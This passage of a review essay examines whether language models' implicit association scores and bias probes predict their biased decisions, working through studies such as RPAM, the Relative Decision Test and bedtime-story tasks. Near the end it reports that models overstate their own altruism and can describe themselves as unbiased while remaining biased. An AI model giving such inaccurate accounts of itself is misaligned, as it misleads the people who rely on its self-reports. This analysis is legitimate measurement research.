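Eight of the nine correlations rose, and their average went from 0.11 to 0.39. Many were still not statistically significant. The 0.91 probably overstates the relationship, because it is the highest of nine values and comes from only 12 models. For the sentiment of generated text, which the toxic words fit less well, the correlation fell for gender (from −0.03 to −0.46) and race (from 0.67 to −0.18), though it rose for religion. Matching the words helped more often than not, but as Cao and colleagues stress, internal measures can fail even after such corrections.

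### Why a matching topic is not enough

A test can concern the same stereotype as an application and still fail to predict the application's bias. Orgad and Belinkov (2022), in *Choose Your Lenses*, show this with models that predict people's occupations from biographies. The test measured how easily a person's gender could be recovered from a model's vectors. In earlier work, Orgad and others had tested vectors for the biographies themselves, and the results explained 57 percent of the variance in one measure of the models' gender bias. Orgad and Belinkov tested vectors for WinoBias sentences instead, and the results explained 2.5 percent.

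Both comparisons used the same models, internal measure and criterion. The topic also matched, since WinoBias is about gender and occupations too. Changing only the text removed the relationship.

The bias measured in an application also depends on the text used to test it. In the original test biographies, more than 90 percent of the nurses were women. Orgad and Belinkov compared the model's precision for women and men in each occupation, and the gap correlated at 0.71 with the share of women in that occupation. When they removed biographies until each occupation had equal numbers of women and men, the correlation became −0.89. A researcher who wants to predict a model's bias must first decide which of these results to count as the bias.

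*When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) offers a statistical reason why results from artificial sentences may not hold for ordinary text. Researchers often use pairs of sentences that differ only in a word such as "he" or "she". The paper's bias detectors scored a perfect 1 on such pairs, but between 0.55 and 0.75 on realistic text. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

These results fit the correspondence principle, since a WEAT built from occupations predicts errors about occupations better than one built from school subjects. But with language models, the test apparently also has to match the application in the kind of sentence used, and the hate speech results suggest that some applications have no simple matching test.

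This limits the usefulness of a general probe. To choose the right words and sentences, a company needs to know what the application will do and have examples of its inputs, and it can then usually test the application directly. The company in the opening example wanted a short association test for uses that nobody had examined, so it could not choose matching words. A matched test could still save work where training the full application is expensive. Even then, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues warn that finding a working combination of words, vectors and task may take as much effort as testing the application.

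### When the two tests are almost the same

Recent studies that report high correlations have mostly used internal and external tests that are very similar. Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues (2025), in *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models*, studied models that represent images and text as vectors in a shared space. In one experiment, they measured whether the vector for a photograph of a face was closer to 25 positive words or 25 negative ones. They then had the model retrieve the 500 closest matches from about 20,000 sentences such as "This is the word happy", and averaged the pleasantness of the words named in those matches. Across 114 analyses of this general kind, the average correlation was 0.83.

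A high correlation is unsurprising here because the model retrieves sentences using the same distances that the internal test measures. Ghate and colleagues argue that the result is not trivial because the strength of the relationship varied between social groups. That variation is informative, but the model was also tested without fine-tuning, which could have changed the relationship.

Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Bias after Prompting*, tested chat-era models, including two versions of Llama 3, and present their results as a challenge to the earlier studies. They used WinoBias sentences for both measures. They took the internal measure by comparing the probabilities that a model gave to the two occupations in each sentence, and the external measure by asking it in a prompt which occupation the pronoun referred to. They calculated how much more often the model chose each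 occupation when the pronoun was male. Across 40 occupations, the two measures correlated at 0.94 or more in every model.

This shows that a model's pattern of stereotypes persists when a user asks it a question instead of reading off its probabilities, but the amount of bias can change. In the larger Llama model, the average bias fell from 22 percent to 10 percent with a simple prompt, even though the pattern barely changed. Instructions can also change the pattern. When the prompt began with statements of the opposite stereotypes, the correlation became −0.62 in the smaller Llama model but stayed at 0.87 in another model, Falcon 40B.

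The results are compatible with the earlier failures because Sivakumar and colleagues compared occupations within one model, using the same sentences twice, whereas Cao and colleagues compared different models, using different tests. A company choosing between models needs the kind of comparison Cao and colleagues made.

### Relative probabilities

*RPAM* (Hodel, West and Caliskan, 2026) introduces the Relative Probability Association Metric (RPAM), which is meant to predict a text-generating model's output from its internal associations. Aylin Caliskan also led the original WEAT study.

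RPAM starts with a sentence such as "These words are associated: man and", and reads off the score, z, that the model gives to each word on a fixed list as a possible next word. It then converts the scores into shares that add up to 1:

share of a word = e^z for that word / sum of e^z for all the words on the list

Suppose the list is "math", "algebra", "poetry" and "art", and their scores after "man" are 2, 1, 1 and 0. Their shares are about 0.53, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.07. The math words average 0.37 and the arts words 0.13, a difference of about 0.23 before rounding. Repeating this with "woman" and other gendered words gives a WEAT-style comparison. Hodel and colleagues instead use a list of pleasant and unpleasant words to measure how strongly a model associates a word with pleasantness.

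Taking shares matters because a model may give every word on the list a low probability after one target and a fairly high probability after another. With raw probabilities, this difference can hide the associations. In one test on GPT-2, RPAM correlated at 0.85 with people's ratings of how pleasant words are, compared with 0.02 without the conversion to shares.

Hodel and colleagues then checked RPAM against the outputs of three models. Mistral-7B-Instruct rated the pleasantness of 399 words from 1 to 5, and two other models classified phrases from film reviews as positive or negative. The F1 score measures agreement for the reviews. It accounts for both false alarms and misses, and guessing would score 0.5. The last column shows how well people's ratings predicted the same outputs.

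| Model and task | Measure | RPAM | Human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, pleasantness of words | correlation | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Mistral-7B, film reviews | F1 | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| GPT-2 fine-tuned on film reviews | F1 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

RPAM clearly tracked the models' answers, but human ratings did so at least as well in all three cases. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, the ratings American college students gave in a 1986 study predicted the model's word ratings better than RPAM did. Hodel and colleagues do not report whether RPAM improves the prediction once the human ratings are known.

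The tasks are also very different from decisions about people. Most of the words and reviews have nothing to do with social groups, and rating a word's pleasantness is close to what RPAM already measures. Hodel and colleagues tested associations with gender, race and age and found all the expected ones in each model, but they compared those results with human associations, not with how the models treat people.

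The models are also old and small. GPT-2 dates from 2019, and the Mistral models have 7 billion parameters. RPAM requires next-word probabilities, which developers of closed models often withhold. Because its correlations compare words within a single model, a company cannot use them to determine which of two models is more biased. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) notes that researchers increasingly treat bias as a "family of context-dependent measurements". On that view, a high correlation for film reviews is a reason to try RPAM on hiring decisions without assuming the result will be the same.

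## Does a chat model's word association score predict its next decision?

GPT-4's word association score predicts its next decision when the decision follows the test in the same conversation. Bai and colleagues found that the more stereotyped GPT-4's word pairings were, the more often it then made a stereotyped choice between two people. This is the most cited evidence that an implicit test predicts what a chat model does. However, the pairings were still in the conversation when the model chose, so they may have influenced that choice. The evidence for a link is much weaker when the test and the decision are in separate conversations.

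### The Relative Decision Test

Bai and colleagues designed the Relative Decision Test to go with their Word Association Test, in which a model assigns each word on a list to one of two names. For the gender–career version, they had the model write short profiles of Julia and Ben, a young married couple. They said the two were running workshops on weddings and management, and asked who should lead which. Assigning weddings to Julia and management to Ben counts as 1, and the reverse counts as 0. The average over many prompts is the share of stereotyped decisions, so 0.5 means no bias.

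The scenarios cover 21 stereotypes, and some related stereotypes share a scenario. In one, a Black and a White preschooler enter a drawing competition, and one has to draw "painful" and the other "joyful". In another, two job seekers apply to be an executive and a secretary. Bai and colleagues kept most of the choices mild so that no single answer would look blatantly prejudiced. In a scenario without people, the model chooses which of two foods, such as cake and carrots, to advertise with a theme like "shameful", and choosing the unhealthy food counts as a biased decision.

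Across the eight models, 65 percent of decisions were stereotyped, the same as for GPT-4 alone. Three other versions of the prompts gave averages of 62 to 64 percent. Bai and colleagues report biased decisions on 19 of the 21 stereotypes, but the supplement lists 13 to 16 for the large-scale runs, depending on the version.

These averages leave out refusals. The models declined to make about 20 percent of the decisions, most often when they had to guess which of two teenagers was holding a weapon or which of two gang members had committed a crime. If we include refusals, about 52 percent of the prompts led to a stereotyped decision, 28 percent to the opposite decision and 20 percent to none. Bai and colleagues report no refusals on the Word Association Test, although they mark a few among the Llama 2 models in the supplement. A model can therefore complete a list of word pairs and then decline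 the matching decision, and we can't predict the refusal from its association score.

### From word pairs to decisions

To test whether the scores predict decisions, Bai and colleagues gave GPT-4 both tasks in a single prompt. GPT-4 paired the words, then wrote the profiles, then made the decision. In research on people, psychologists compare each person's test score with that person's behavior, and Bai and colleagues treated each conversation as the equivalent of one person.

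They analyzed 617 of these conversations with a logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of a yes-or-no outcome change with a predictor. The result was:

log(odds of a stereotyped decision) = 0.457 + 0.986 × association score

The coefficient of 0.986 has a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.753 to 1.219. It corresponds to an odds ratio of 2.68 (*e* to the power of 0.986), so the odds of a stereotyped decision are 2.68 times as high at a score of 1 as at a score of 0. The paper describes this as an increase in the "chance" of such a decision, but the ratio applies to the odds. If the chance were 50 percent at a score of 0 (even odds), it would be about 73 percent at a score of 1 (odds of 2.68 to 1).

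According to the full equation, GPT-4 made a stereotyped decision 61 percent of the time when its word pairs were perfectly balanced (a score of 0) and 81 percent of the time when they were perfectly stereotyped. The score therefore helped predict the decision, but GPT-4 favored stereotyped decisions even at a score of 0.

The relationship was 0.35 when expressed as a correlation. That is well above the average correlation of 0.10 between people's IAT scores and discrimination, and close to the 0.37 that Kurdi and colleagues found in the 13 studies that met all their conditions.

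The strength of the relationship differed between race, gender, religion and health. The regression also pools all 21 stereotypes, and some had both higher association scores and more stereotyped decisions than others. When Bai and colleagues averaged the results for each stereotype, the correlation rose to 0.65. Part of the pooled result may therefore reflect differences between stereotypes rather than between conversations about the same stereotype. Giving each stereotype its own baseline in the regression would have separated these two effects.

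WEAT-style scores from OpenAI's embedding models predicted the decisions less well than the word pairs did, with a correlation of 0.19. This comparison favors the word pairs because GPT-4 wrote them just before each decision, whereas the embeddings came from separate models.

Two smaller checks gave similar results. With GPT-4's temperature set to zero, which removes most of the randomness from its answers, the odds ratio was about 9 across 210 prompts. Llama 3 8B, a small open model, gave 133 usable answers and a coefficient of 0.95, almost the same as GPT-4's. Its confidence interval was wide, from 0.09 to 1.81, which corresponds to odds ratios from 1.1 to 6.1. Association scores from Llama's final-layer vectors did not predict its decisions. Newer models may behave differently because many reason before answering, which Apsel and Jones found lowers some association scores.

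### Do the word pairs cause the decision?

A language model chooses each word based on the text so far. When GPT-4 assigned the workshops, that text included its own list, perhaps with "management – Ben" and "wedding – Julia" on it. It could have picked Ben for the management workshop just to be consistent with the list. If it had sorted the list by a rule, such as giving career words to the man and family words to the woman, it could easily have extended the rule to the workshops.

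One answer in the supplement may show this. A model recommended Jason as head of a project and Sandra as supporter, citing Sandra's "submissive and obedient qualities". The decision prompt for this stereotype mentions only the two roles, but "submissive" is on the association test's word list. Bai and colleagues do not say whether the example came from a combined prompt, so the model may have used the word without having seen it in the prompt.

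Suppose a researcher sends GPT-4 the same combined prompt 100 times. The conversations start out identical and diverge only because the model picks its words partly at random. If the conversations with more stereotyped word pairs also end in more stereotyped decisions, the influence must have passed through the text, because no conversation has a lasting disposition that the others lack. If the researcher ran the two tasks in separate conversations and matched them up afterwards, the expected correlation would be zero.

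The prompts in the actual experiment also varied in their names and words, which could produce a correlation in another way. "Julia" and "wedding" might lead to more stereotyped responses than "Rebecca" and "relatives" in both tasks. This correlation would remain if the tasks were run in separate conversations with the same names and words. The published regression does not separate this effect from the influence of the earlier text.

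This weakens Bai and colleagues' reason for combining the tasks, which was to account for "individual" differences. A manager who takes an IAT is still the same person when interviewing applicants later that week, but a new conversation with GPT-4 normally starts without the word pairs from the old one. A company would want to run the test once and rely on the result in thousands of later conversations, so it needs a correlation that holds when the test and the decision are in separate conversations.

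A researcher could measure the influence of the word list directly by replacing GPT-4's pairs with invented ones that reverse the stereotype, such as "wedding – Ben", and then asking for the decision. If stereotyped decisions became less common, the list itself must have caused the change.

In their main runs, Bai and colleagues gave the two tests separately, which allows a rough comparison. Across the 21 stereotypes, GPT-4's average association scores from those runs correlate at about −0.10 with its average decisions, compared with 0.65 in the combined prompt. For the four stereotypes about ethnic groups, the association test used pleasant and unpleasant words, but the decisions were about jobs. Across the other 17, the correlation is about 0.24, with a confidence interval from about −0.3 to 0.6. The lower correlations suggest that giving both tests in one conversation strengthened the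 relationship, but there are too few stereotypes to tell by how much.

### A decision that mirrors the test

Even in separate conversations, the two tasks would be very similar, because writing "Ben" after "management" on a list is close to assigning Ben to the management workshop. Bai and colleagues acknowledge this in the supplement, where they write that the correlation "serves primarily as a sanity check" and that how well the test represents bias in other decisions remains an open question.

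Bai and colleagues also defend the similarity. Earlier comparisons of intrinsic and extrinsic measures had often failed, and one reason was that the tests and the applications concerned different things. They therefore matched the content deliberately, as the correspondence principle recommends. An earlier version of the paper, *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024), quoted Kurdi and colleagues' advice to ask under what conditions implicit measures and behavior are more closely related, instead of whether they are related at all.

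The defense is reasonable for a first study, because if the score had failed to predict even a closely matched decision, there would be little reason to try it on anything else. But a company that cares about workshop assignments can test them directly, since that takes one prompt, just as the association test does.

### Comparing two people or judging one

In the Relative Decision Test, a model that assigns management to Ben must assign weddings to Julia, even if it rates her as nearly as good a manager. A slight preference can therefore produce the same stereotyped assignment every time. Bai and colleagues chose this format because research on people suggested that comparisons reveal more implicit bias than separate judgments do.

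In a test of the format's effect, GPT-4 judged one person at a time. It still paired the words first, but then wrote a single profile and answered yes or no to one suggestion, such as that Ben should lead a workshop on home. The table shows how often it said yes, averaged over all 21 stereotypes. The "unfavorable" role is the one the stereotype gives to the marginalized group.

| Person | Unfavorable role (such as the home workshop) | Favorable role (such as the career workshop) |
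|---|---|---|
| Member of the marginalized group (such as Julia) | 85% | 97% |
| Member of the other group (such as Ben) | 59% | 93% |

GPT-4 approved marginalized people for the favorable roles at least as often as it approved others. The remaining bias was in the unfavorable roles, for which it approved people outside the marginalized group much less often. It approved Julia for the career workshop 94 percent of the time and Ben 100 percent of the time. It approved Julia for the home workshop every time and Ben 69 percent of the time. If a model with these preferences had to give each person one workshop, it would tend to assign Julia to the home workshop, even though it almost always approved her for the career workshop.

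Some odd results also don't show up in the averages. GPT-4 approved women for science classes 91 percent of the time but men only 18 percent, and it approved men for humanities classes even less often. This is a large gender difference, but it isn't the stereotype the test was designed to detect.

Since the word pairs came first in this version too, their presence in the conversation was not enough to produce the bias seen in the forced choice. Bai and colleagues report only averages for these yes-or-no answers, so the experiment does not show whether association scores predict judgments about a single person.

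Real decisions take both forms. A bank can approve every qualified borrower, but an employer with one vacancy has to compare applicants. The employer has evidence about those applicants, whereas in the Relative Decision Test the model is given names and topics, makes up the profiles itself, and then justifies its choice with them. In one example, a model chose Daniel over Julia to lead a workshop because of his "extensive experience in a corporate environment", which it had made up. This may reveal stereotypes in how models write about people, but it is a poor guide to how they would judge a real résumé.

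In *What to make of implicit biases in LLM output?*, a blog post on the earlier version of the paper, Jessica Hullman (2024) argued that the findings were unsurprising. Developers want a model to drop offensive associations but keep many others, including accurate ones about men and women. Fine-tuning changes the model's responses to the kinds of prompt it covers but may not change its responses to others, so a determined researcher can always find prompts that bring a stereotype back. Hullman considered the study well done but warned that the size of such effects depends on how researchers choose their prompts, and that there is no agreed standard for choosing them.

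The supplement supports this warning. When GPT-4 assigned men and women to leading and supporting roles, it followed the stereotype in 60 percent of decisions with the main version of the prompts, and in 52, 26 and 70 percent with the other three. Each figure comes from about 50 decisions, so chance could shift it by about 13 points either way, which is not enough to explain the gap between 26 and 70. There is therefore no single level of bias for an association test to predict. Hullman suggested judging such tests by how likely their tasks are to occur in practice, and gave ranking résumés as an example of a task worth studying.

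### Evidence from separate prompts

Two later studies measured associations and decisions in separate prompts, though neither repeated Bai and colleagues' pair of tasks exactly. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* used Chilean surnames, some of which are typical of the country's elite. In the association test, a model was given a person's surname and divided 100 points among possible backgrounds, such as more and less prestigious universities. In the decision test, it scored candidates for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid. Each candidate appeared under different surnames with the same qualifications.

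Most of the eight models clearly associated the elite surnames with high status. Gemini 3.6 Flash, for example, gave them 62 more high-status points on average than common surnames. But its scores for candidates hardly changed with the surname, nor did those of most other models. Across the 80 results (ten pairs of elite and common surnames in each model), the correlation between the strength of the association and the effect on decisions was 0.065, with a confidence interval from roughly −0.16 to 0.28.

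This correlation was bound to be low because the decisions showed so little bias. The association test would still have failed a company that used it, because strong associations would have been a false alarm. The study can't show why the relationship disappeared, because it changed several things at once. It put the tasks in separate prompts, but it also supplied real qualifications, had the models judge candidates one at a time, and used decisions that did not mirror the test.

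*Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* built on Bai and colleagues' finding that association scores correlate with biased decisions, and it kept the forced choice between two options. The seven models that had mostly paired negative words with "transgender" also had to decide whether a transgender or a cisgender patient should get a medical appointment. The OpenAI and Gemini models favored the transgender patient for HIV tests and mental health care, while most of the seven favored the cisgender patient for gynecology and breast care.

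A general association between "transgender" and negative words cannot predict preferences that change direction with the type of appointment. The correspondence principle suggests that a test pairing the two groups with particular medical services might have done better. The preferences also depended on how much information the prompt gave. When it described symptoms of similar urgency for both patients, the gap in preference between them shrank but did not disappear. The study did not calculate a correlation between the two tasks.

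Bai and colleagues propose the association score as a "first indicator" of a problem, to show where to investigate further, since nobody can list every decision a model might get wrong. This is a more modest claim than reliable prediction, but it still requires that the stereotypes with high scores be the ones that most need investigating. The table lists the five stereotypes with the most biased decisions, followed by the two with the highest association scores. Its figures are averages across the eight models from the main runs, in which the two tests were separate.

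| Stereotype | Association score (−1 to 1) | Stereotyped decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Asian people | −0.03 | 78% |
| Arab and Muslim people | −0.11 | 75% |
| Gender and career | 0.36 | 74% |
| Hispanic people | −0.02 | 74% |
| Black people (names or accents) | −0.03 | 72% |
| The words "black" and "white" | 0.71 | 64% |
| Dark and light skin | 0.78 | 54% |

For the four ethnic groups, the association test paired names with pleasant and unpleasant words. The decisions were about higher- and lower-status jobs, and the main runs identified people by their accents. A test that paired the same groups with job titles might have been a better warning. But an auditor would only choose that test after suspecting a problem with jobs, and a first indicator is supposed to find problems that nobody suspects yet. An auditor who started with the highest association scores would have checked hiring by ethnicity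 nearly last.

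## Do models that score worse on a probe also behave worse?

Models with more stereotyped word associations also tend to make more stereotyped decisions, but the evidence comes from decisions that closely resemble the test. When researchers compared models on more realistic tasks, such as writing bedtime stories, scores on simple bias tests did not identify the less biased models. Most of these studies are too small to rule out a moderate relationship. A company choosing between models, or a regulator deciding which to inspect, therefore has little reason to trust a ranking based on a probe.

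### The same two tasks across many models

GPT-4's word pairs predicted its next decision, but that comparison was between conversations with one model, so it can't show whether models with higher scores discriminate more. Bai and colleagues' averages for eight models give some reason to doubt that they do. Larger models usually had higher association scores, but their decisions were not more biased. GPT-4's decisions, for example, were no more stereotyped than average.

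In *Investigating Implicit Bias in Large Language Models*, Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2024) gave versions of both tasks to 54 models, including some compressed copies of the same model. They scored each answer only by its direction, giving 1 if it leaned toward the stereotype, −1 if it leaned the other way and 0 otherwise, so a slightly stereotyped list of word pairs counted as much as a perfectly stereotyped one. They averaged these scores for each model.

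These published results are the best evidence that a probe can rank models by their behavior. Across the 54 models, average association scores and average decision scores correlate at about 0.59. The correlation is still 0.53 without Gemma 2 27B, which scored exactly zero on decisions, and it is 0.67 among the eleven models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Gemma 2 9B had the lowest association score and the seventh-lowest decision score.

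Part of the correlation may come from refusals and garbled answers rather than stereotypes, though. If these counted as 0, a model that often gave them would score low on both tasks. The decisions also mirrored the word test, as in the original study. The ranking could also mislead a company choosing between particular models. The association scores were 28 percent for one version of GPT-4 and 90 percent for Llama 3 70B, but their decision scores were 90 and 87 percent.

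The decision scores are also hard to reconcile with the earlier ones. Under Kumar and colleagues' formula, a score of 90 percent means that GPT-4 made the stereotyped choice at least 90 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent in the original study. Differences in the version of GPT-4, the prompts or the scoring could explain the gap.

### From next words to bedtime stories

*Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2025) examined whether a standard test of gender bias could predict what models write at greater length. The researchers gave a model the start of a sentence, such as "accountant is", and recorded the probability that the next word would be one of 11 male words (such as "he" or "his") or one of 11 female words. They converted these probabilities into shares that add up to 1 and repeated the test for 40 occupations, half mostly male and half mostly female. Unlike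 in the IAT, the models did not sort words into groups.

They summarized the results with three measures. Here is an invented example with three occupations:

| Occupation | Male share | Female share | Male minus female |
|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.6 |
| mechanic | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| secretary | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

- *Neutrality* is the average size of the difference, ignoring its direction: (0.6 + 0.8 + 0.2) / 3 = 0.53. Despite the name, a higher score means a less neutral model.
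- *Skew* is the average difference with its sign, which shows whether the model favors men overall: (−0.6 + 0.8 + 0.2) / 3 = 0.13.
- *Stereotype* counts a difference as positive if it fits the stereotype and negative if it doesn't. The secretary goes against the stereotype here, so the result is (0.6 + 0.8 − 0.2) / 3 = 0.40.

The researchers then had the models write bedtime stories about a child who grows up to have one of the occupations, short profiles of imaginary product users, and simple paragraphs for people learning English. They collected at least 30 texts for each occupation and task, classified each text as male or female by its pronouns, and calculated the same three measures as in the standard test. The topic was also the same, but the texts were longer and closer to what people ask models to write.

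Nine models did the writing tasks, but only seven could take the standard test, because the developers of GPT-4 and Mixtral 8x7B did not provide the necessary probabilities. The seven were three sizes of Llama 2 and four sizes of Flan-PaLM, an older Google model. The table shows rank correlations, which compare the models' order on the standard test with their order on each writing task.

| Writing task | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
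|---|---|---|---|
| Bedtime stories | −0.07 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| User profiles | −0.25 | 0.54 | −0.36 |
| English exercises | 0.18 | −0.39 | 0.54 |

The nine correlations average 0.12, and none is statistically significant. With only seven models, though, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship. A strong and general relationship is unlikely, because some of the correlations are positive and others are negative.

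Lum and colleagues also checked whether the standard test could be used to choose the least biased model. Among the three sizes of Llama 2, the middle one, with 13 billion parameters, always scored as the least biased on the test. It was also the least biased on the writing tasks in three of nine comparisons, as we would expect from choosing at random. Among all seven models, the one with the best test score was never the least biased on the writing tasks. Random choices would also be wrong in all nine comparisons about a quarter of the time, so the test was no better than chance but not clearly worse.

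This second comparison is less informative because Lum and colleagues treated the most negative skew and stereotype scores as the least biased. A model that wrote only about women would therefore have ranked as the least biased on skew, although few people would call it unbiased. This scoring choice affects which model counts as the best but not the correlations.

The small number of models can't fully explain the weak correlations. Lum and colleagues also compared occupations within each Llama 2 model, which gave them 40 data points instead of seven, and again found little relationship. The pronouns a model preferred after "nurse is" poorly predicted whether its stories about nurses had a male or female main character. When they reworded the prompts, scores on the standard test changed more than scores on the writing tasks. Averaging the test over ten wordings should have removed some of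 this noise, but the correlations stayed low.

By contrast, Sivakumar and colleagues found correlations of 0.94 or more across occupations. They used the same sentences for both measures, whereas Lum and colleagues kept the occupations the same but changed the kind of text.

### Which behavior should the test predict?

A model's bias ranking on one of the three writing tasks also did little to predict its ranking on the other two. Across all nine models, the average rank correlation was 0.04 between stories and user profiles, 0.06 between stories and English exercises, and 0.18 between profiles and exercises.

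This limits how well any single test could do. If three behaviors are unrelated, no score can correlate with all three at more than 0.58 (1 divided by the square root of 3). A test that predicted stories perfectly would not correlate with the other two. The low correlations in the table are therefore not entirely due to flaws in the standard test. If models have no general level of gender bias, no test can measure one. However, with only nine models, Lum and colleagues could not rule out moderate relationships between the writing tasks.

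The writing tasks are only a first step toward testing real use. Lum and colleagues did not vary the prompts as much as real users would, or measure whether the texts affected anyone. They advise teachers concerned about gender balance to test the exercises they plan to use.

Rankings can also depend on what a researcher counts as bias. *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?* (Berrayana, Rooney and colleagues, 2025) ranked five models with three common methods: multiple-choice questions that invite stereotyped guesses, another language model's ratings of answers to loaded questions, and a comparison of how positively models wrote about different groups. On nationality, Llama 3.1 8B came last on the multiple-choice questions, second on the ratings and third on tone.

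The likely reason is that Llama 3.1 8B was cautious. In one question, a speaker takes a British and an Iranian friend to an event and says that only the Iranian should have come, because the other was rude to the guests. Asked who is rude, the model replied that the question could not be answered. The correct answer was the British friend, so the model lost a point. The other two methods tend to give higher scores for such caution. A company would have to decide whether it wanted a cautious model before it could say which ranking was right.

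### A test that almost every model passes

Andric (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?*, studied altruism instead of social bias and compared an association test with choices in 24 models from nine companies. For the test, each model sorted 32 words, such as "generous" and "greedy", under "self-interest" or "other-interest". A score of 1 meant the model put every positive word under other-interest and every negative word under self-interest.

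To measure behavior, Andric asked models to advise a friend in 17 situations with two options, such as keeping $100 or donating it. Andric had first tried three options, but every model chose the balanced one every time. With two, the models chose to help others 65.6 percent of the time on average, ranging from 48 percent for Mistral Nemo to 85 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The correlation between the two measures was 0.22, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.19 to 0.57. Because that interval includes a weak negative relationship, no relationship and a fairly strong positive one, Andric's conclusion that implicit associations do not predict behavior is too strong. If the true correlation were 0.30, a study of 24 models would produce a statistically significant result only about three times in ten.

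An earlier pilot with eight models found a correlation of −0.63, meaning that models with more altruistic associations tended to behave more selfishly. With so few models, the confidence interval runs from about −0.92 to 0.13, so the result was also compatible with no relationship. Chance alone could explain the difference between this estimate and the later one of 0.22.

The full study also had a *ceiling effect*, meaning that many scores were too close to the maximum to distinguish between models. The average association score was 0.87, and ten of the 24 models scored above 0.9. Mistral Nemo made the least altruistic choices and Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the most altruistic ones, but both had an association score of 0.96.

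A ceiling usually makes a correlation look weaker than it would with a harder test, and it may have done so here. But someone choosing a model with the existing test can't usefully rank the models if their scores are nearly the same, even if the underlying relationship is strong.

Scores probably hit a ceiling because of the choice of words. "Selfish" belongs under "self-interest" by definition, so a model can score high just by knowing what the words mean. Andric acknowledges that the test measures explicit associations between meanings, not unconscious attitudes. A better test might use words less obviously connected with altruism.

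Another problem is that some of the choices are debatable. In one situation, a stranger is drowning and the friend can wait for help or swim out. Waiting counts as the self-focused option, although it may be the safer advice. With only 17 situations, changing one answer would move a model's score by about 6 percentage points. The standard deviation between models was only 8.8 points, so a few debatable items could noticeably change the ranking.

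Ceiling effects also occur in tests of bias. More than half of the 54 decision scores that Kumar and colleagues published are above 90 percent, which makes the most biased models hard to rank. The Straattaal version of the Word Association Test also had a ceiling effect when Oldenhof and colleagues gave it to people, which may be why people's scores did not correlate significantly with their direct ratings of the same association.

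### When two tests agree

Language models' scores on the word test varied much more in the Straattaal study, and they correlated with the models' direct ratings at 0.58. The correlation rose to 0.67 when the word test's prompt named the two ways of speaking and the ethnic backgrounds, although the paper later gives this figure as 0.73. Naming the groups made the word test more like the rating task, which always named them.

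Each model contributes three data points to those figures, because Oldenhof and colleagues also had the models answer as a speaker of Straattaal and as a non-speaker. If we instead average each model's published scores over all the instructions, the rank correlation across the seven models is about 0.82. Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.1 come first and second on both tests, and Qwen3-30B comes last on both.

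Both tests measure, in different ways, whether a model links Straattaal with migrants, so their agreement is not evidence about behavior. To find out whether the scores predict discrimination, researchers would have to give the same models a decision, such as grading essays or choosing between job applicants who write differently. A model could accurately link Straattaal with the people who tend to speak it and still grade their essays fairly, while a model with little information about Straattaal might mark the essays down because it treated the unfamiliar words as mistakes.

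We also can't infer a link between the word test and unfair grading from their separate correlations with the direct ratings. The ratings correlate with the word test at 0.67. Even if a later study found that they correlated with unfair grading at 0.67 too, the correlation between the word test and unfair grading could be anywhere from −0.10 to 1, because each might be related to a different part of the variation in the ratings.

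### Asking the model instead

If direct ratings and word tests measure much the same thing, a company might simply ask a model how it will behave. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) studied when such self-reports are accurate in 11 models, across four behaviors. One questionnaire measured broad personality traits, such as agreeableness. The other asked about the model's intentions and attitudes toward the specific behavior, such as whether it meant to be careful in a particular card game.

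They gave each model the questionnaires and tasks 54 times, varying the randomness of its answers, the system prompt and the policy that the questions described. They then calculated a correlation within each model. The personality traits predicted almost nothing. The specific questions did better, but the results depended on whether the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation:

| Behavior | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
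|---|---|---|
| Adjusting confidence in factual answers | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Giving way to someone else's opinion | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Taking risks in a card game | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Stereotyping on a text version of the IAT | −0.59 | −0.66 |

The second row shows that a ranking of models by their behavior can depend on what came earlier in the conversation. Some models almost never gave way after answering the questionnaire, but did so 75 to 100 percent of the time in a separate conversation. Qwen3 235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 changed the most, looking very independent in one setting and very compliant in the other. A tester therefore has to specify the conditions in which the behavior matters before asking whether a probe predicts it.

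The last row treats the IAT as the behavior to predict, so it does not show whether an implicit test predicts anything else. Kocielnik and colleagues interpret the negative correlations to mean that models with stronger intentions to avoid bias show more bias. But their scoring could produce this result even if a model's bias never changed. They asked about two policies, sorting without bias and sorting by intuition, and scored the model's answers by how well they fit each policy.

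Suppose a model's bias is always 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. On a scale from 1 to 7, it rates its intention to sort without bias at 6 and its intention to sort by intuition at 2. Its answers score 0.2 for fit with the first policy and 0.8 for fit with the second. The higher rating goes with the poorer fit, so the correlation between rating and fit is negative. The model has wrongly described itself as unbiased, but its bias has not increased with its intention to avoid bias.

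All the correlations in the table are within models. Kocielnik and colleagues add that self-report and behavior also correlate across models, and they consider self-report useful for choosing a model. With 11 models, such a correlation has to exceed about 0.60 to be statistically significant.

The 24 models in Andric's study also rated their own altruism on 15 statements, which allows a direct comparison between asking models and testing their associations. Their ratings averaged 77.5 on a scale from 0 to 100, while they chose to help others 65.6 percent of the time. Andric takes this as evidence that models overestimate their altruism, although a rating and a percentage of choices are not really on the same scale. The gap matters less for ranking, because self-reports would still put the models in the right order if every model overstated its altruism by 12 points.

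The self-reports correlated with the choices at 0.36, compared with 0.22 for the association test. The two measures correlated with each other at 0.34, so their predictions partly overlap. Controlling for self-report lowers the association test's correlation with the choices to about 0.11, while controlling for the association test lowers self-report's correlation only to about 0.31. None of these correlations is statistically significant, so self-report may not be the better predictor, but these results are no reason to use the association test instead.

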